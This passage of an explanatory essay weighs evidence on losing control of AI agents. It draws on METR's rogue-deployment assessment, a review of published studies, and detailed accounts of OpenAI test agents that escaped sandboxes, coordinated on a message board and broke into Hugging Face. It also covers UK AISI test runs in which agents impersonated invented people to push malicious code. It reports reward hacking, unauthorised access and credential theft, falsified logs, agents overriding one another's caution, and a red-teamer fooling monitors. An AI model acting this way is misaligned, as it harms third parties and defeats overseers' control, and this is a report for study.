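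The 46% figure measures only what agents do without help between a request and its result. OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, gave the agents access and wanted them to succeed. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Heavy use of agents may make unauthorised ones harder to spot. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers used up to $23,000. At that level of use, a small group of unauthorised agents could use thousands of dollars of computing power a day without standing out.

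### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The more AI speeds up AI research, the less time people have to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

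Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

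That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got a lower value, 1.4, and offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

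METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

Both figures could be roughly right. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

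1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *k* = 12, the process runs twice as fast when *s* is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the speedup would rise only to 2.2 times, because people would still have to do the rest. For the process to go much faster, AI has to take over more kinds of work, such as deciding which experiment to run next. This is a simplification, since the pace of research isn't the same as the pace of improvement in models.

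Outsiders can't easily check how close AI is to taking over that work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also had no access to the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

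Mowshowitz (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He sees no clear bottleneck to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. But he also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have little evidence to test that view.

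In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

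These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But the review shows that even the company that set such a threshold can be unsure whether it has been crossed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

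This evidence doesn't measure whether a system could act against people, because Anthropic could double its pace of research with models that follow instructions exactly.

### Whether agents could start a rogue deployment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines what would happen if agents inside AI companies turned against their developers. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them.

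METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own without any person's knowledge or approval. For example, an agent might start copies of itself on the company's own computers and keep them off the list of approved jobs. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed agents' means, the harmful actions they are able to carry out, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. In a test called MirrorCode, for example, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting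 the behaviour of adversaries.

Motive concerns whether agents might attempt something harmful. METR assessed this mainly from real incidents and cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Some broke out of sandboxes, used resources they weren't meant to have or erased evidence. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

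An AI system's opportunity to escape human control depends on whether the company's safeguards would stop the attempt. METR found that the best models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work. Monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model can't plan something that complicated without writing its reasoning down, so METR concluded that current models would find this very hard.

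METR judged that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

This is the most relevant of these measurements to the argument from speed, because it covers attempts by people to stop the system. It suggests that in early 2026 agents might have had the advantage of surprise until people noticed them. In terms of the intervention window, the companies' weak point was noticing the first sign, after which they would probably have had time to act.

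The verdict is still a judgement based on separate pieces of evidence. METR didn't release agents and have a company try to track them down. A human researcher also differs from a model, which might be worse at planning an attack but could try far more variations of it.

METR acknowledges limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also remove this information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to the conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These limits probably make the report more favorable to the companies than a fully independent one would have been, but they don't make the main finding wrong.

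The finding is also almost nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If time horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, they have grown about fivefold since March. A rogue deployment would also need stealth and strategic judgement to survive a search, and these may have improved more slowly, as METR's November results for judgement suggest.

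### Grading the published experiments

METR's conclusion draws on private access that most researchers lack. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and five colleagues instead consider how much the published experiments prove, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation.

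Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the experiment measures what it is supposed to, for instance real deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study rated "insufficient" on any kind of validity counted as speculative evidence. A study with mostly "caution" ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly good ratings counted as strong evidence.

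Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from sound training). Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it conflicted.

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". This rating was the least stable, since stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". It was hard to tell from the experiments whether a model understood its situation or had memorised facts about itself.

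Uuk and colleagues grade loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the event is. A doctor might likewise have only weak evidence of a dangerous infection because the right test hasn't been done. That wouldn't show that the infection was unlikely, and the doctor would have good reason to order the test.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, when the time horizons METR measured were still a few hours at most. It also defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including cases where developers simply cannot reliably predict or steer a system. A model that cheats on tests could partly meet that definition even if it were easy to switch off.

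Uuk and colleagues suspect that their sample favours alarming results, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and experiments that find nothing attract less attention. That makes the modest grade more striking, but they graded each property separately and didn't model how the properties would work together. An agent that can both deceive its overseers and copy itself might be much more dangerous than one that can do only one of these.

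None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues think such validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a system could escape and resist recapture would be to let it try on the open internet, with real companies and police trying to stop it. If it succeeded, nobody could end the experiment. Uuk and colleagues therefore recommend more realistic test environments and better reporting of real incidents, but warn that people might not detect the most serious incidents or be able to recover from them.

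## Test agents that left their sandboxes in 2026

Something close to that experiment happened by accident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

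### Early signs in May and June

OpenAI's test agents mostly had no direct internet access, but many needed to install software, which they got from an internal package store with a limited internet connection. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but left a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

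By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

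The agents kept using the store so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken it over with administrator rights. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading this response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. Colleagues had seen the board in May and again on 27 June, but that information hadn't reached the response leaders. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

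### The attack on Hugging Face

Six minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. That evening they had a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened over the next five days. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

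The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. On 10 July, an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents extracted the first confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

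At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by then or soon afterwards. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended the runs. So the attack had already slowed when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

The damage was limited. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with cybersecurity tests. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

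### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. Detection took time because neither staff nor software connected the signals that several layers of security software raised during the attack, or gave them high enough priority, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT consultancy noze. The attack also peaked over a weekend. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Serious alerts now page someone at Hugging Face within minutes on any day.

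Hugging Face also used AI to work out what the agents had done, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers.

OpenAI took longer to notice. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking further into the company's research network.

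At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and created a new administrator account.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

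That day, staff blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure that followed. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August.

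### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

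Many of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, perhaps because it counted tasks as solved when models obtained the flag by another route. OpenAI also gave some agents enough computing power to keep working for days. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

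Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

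Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. The company inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, think the main aim was to find out how the scorer worked, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Either way, this was reward hacking on a very large scale.

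OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. When a tool was missing or broken, agents in training sometimes completed the task by probing parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch, and training rewarded them for it. This probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings, which probably made them more likely to cooperate in others.

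Agents could also override one another's caution. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission to continue. A few agents stayed out of the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

### Disabled safeguards and limited access

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and gave the agents only light general instructions. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests.

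In later experiments, OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests that ordinary customers face a much lower risk. But making each agent 100 times less likely to misbehave wouldn't necessarily make such incidents 100 times rarer. A single agent started the main message board and hundreds of others followed, so with tens of thousands of agents running, one that misbehaves could be enough to start an incident, even if such agents are very rare.

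Wijk and colleagues' investigation makes the evidence on this incident unusually good, but its scope was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the early signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI is therefore the only source on the decision of 27 June.

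The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge making some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

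The amount of material was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Agents had also falsified some of the actions recorded in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

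### A test at the UK AI Security Institute

A second case became public a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

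In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm, though it says some came close.

AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. Faulty instructions also led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

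This case involved a different organisation and mostly a different developer's model, but it resembled OpenAI's in several ways. The task was hard, the agents were persistent, and one left public messages offering to work with others, which later agents found and used. Anthropic has also had incidents in its own tests, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* mentions sandbox breakouts at both companies.

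### Search, control and resources

OpenAI's agents searched well where they could test their ideas. They tried many approaches at once and found several flaws that the companies using the software didn't know about. Wijk and colleagues think the group got further than a single agent of similar ability would have, even one that ran for a very long time. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but gave the other agents information.

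But the agents couldn't test their main assumption, that the scorer would check their methods. An agent could learn how the scorer behaved only by submitting an answer, which ended its run. Hundreds of agents therefore put days of work into a problem that didn't exist. In the UK test, the most serious plan failed at the step that required persuading a person. Both failures came at points the agents couldn't test in advance, where search is weakest.

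The incident is also the clearest real example so far of agents pursuing instrumental goals. Internet access, credentials and administrator rights were useful for almost any task, and agents with different tasks all sought them. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. This behavior is closer to power-seeking than ordinary cheating is, because these agents took more access than their own tasks required and shared it with other agents.

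Still, the agents were all trying to beat the same scorer, and nothing in their published reasoning suggests a plan to take control from people. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw where agents discussed falsifying records, they aimed to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. People lost some control as a side effect of the agents' attempts to raise their test scores. This supports the second premise, which doesn't require agents to value power for its own sake.

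The agents also needed few resources. They began with a sandbox and a login for installing software, and had no money, robots or hired people. Each new credential helped them get others, and they ended up with administrator rights at two companies.

The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, where their models ran throughout, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent copied its model's weights to an outside computer. Once the company knew it had to stop the agents, it could therefore do so by ending their runs.

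Regaining control was therefore neither extremely costly nor impossible, so the incident doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control. It was probably a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees. It is also consistent with METR's conclusion from early 2026 that a rogue deployment might start unnoticed but that a determined effort to shut it down would succeed.

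### Machine speed or slow recognition

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. On the busiest day, 11 July, they averaged just over five a minute. By comparison, Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second. A small team of human hackers working in shifts could probably have typed commands as fast as these agents did, although it would have struggled to explore so many approaches at once.

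OpenAI had far more time to intervene than Knight Capital did. An internal team saw the first signs about six and a half weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The security alert of 27 June came two weeks before, and the discovery that agents had taken over the package store came six days before. The people who responded on 27 June had noticed the problem within about a day. They then decided to let the test continue, and a faster alarm would not have changed that decision.

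Noticing the problem wasn't enough on 5 July either. Staff acted quickly, but they treated the episode as a software flaw. They fixed the flaw and restarted the same kind of test, and the agents found another way out within about a day. To prevent this, people would have had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was the problem and that agents searching this hard would probably find the next flaw too.

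Speed mattered more once the agents were inside a company's systems. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours, on a weekend. On 19 July, they made large gains in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and the first shutdowns. That response time would be respectable for many ordinary security incidents.

Slow recognition therefore seems to be the main reason the attack happened, while machine speed helps explain how far it went. The UK case is similar. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July and AISI's security team did not notice them until 28 July, but staff then stopped every run within an hour.

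OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents stated their plans very openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and they may work less well if the next incident looks different.

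Its new rule about decisions may be more valuable. When the most serious kind of alert comes in, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight Capital had no such rule making stopping the default. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The 27 June alert was real, so the rule would have led to a pause then too if the alert had been classified as equally serious.

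### Disagreement about what it means

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The UK case makes the combination look less rare. Hard or faulty tasks are common in AI testing, and developers are deliberately making their models more persistent and better at working together.

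A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI's agents hacked because OpenAI told them to and removed the safeguards. AISI says the set-up of its own test partly enabled the behaviour it saw, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small number of events. This is a good reason not to expect the same from a customer's chatbot. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because AI companies run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their products have. OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task's scope.

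Calling these agents "rogue" can mislead because the word suggests revolt, when they were pursuing the score they were given. But it is also wrong to say that they simply did as they were told.

Some critics thought OpenAI was advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the company's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A developer may well benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But the attack itself isn't in doubt, since Hugging Face detected and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

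Legal responsibility is also unclear. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet. Hutchins points out that the law covers people who *knowingly* break into a computer, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

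Schneier adds that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the attack would have caused an international crisis. For several days, Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had attacked it but didn't know whose they were. If the target had been a power grid, a government might have had to decide how to respond before the company that could switch the agents off knew they were its own.
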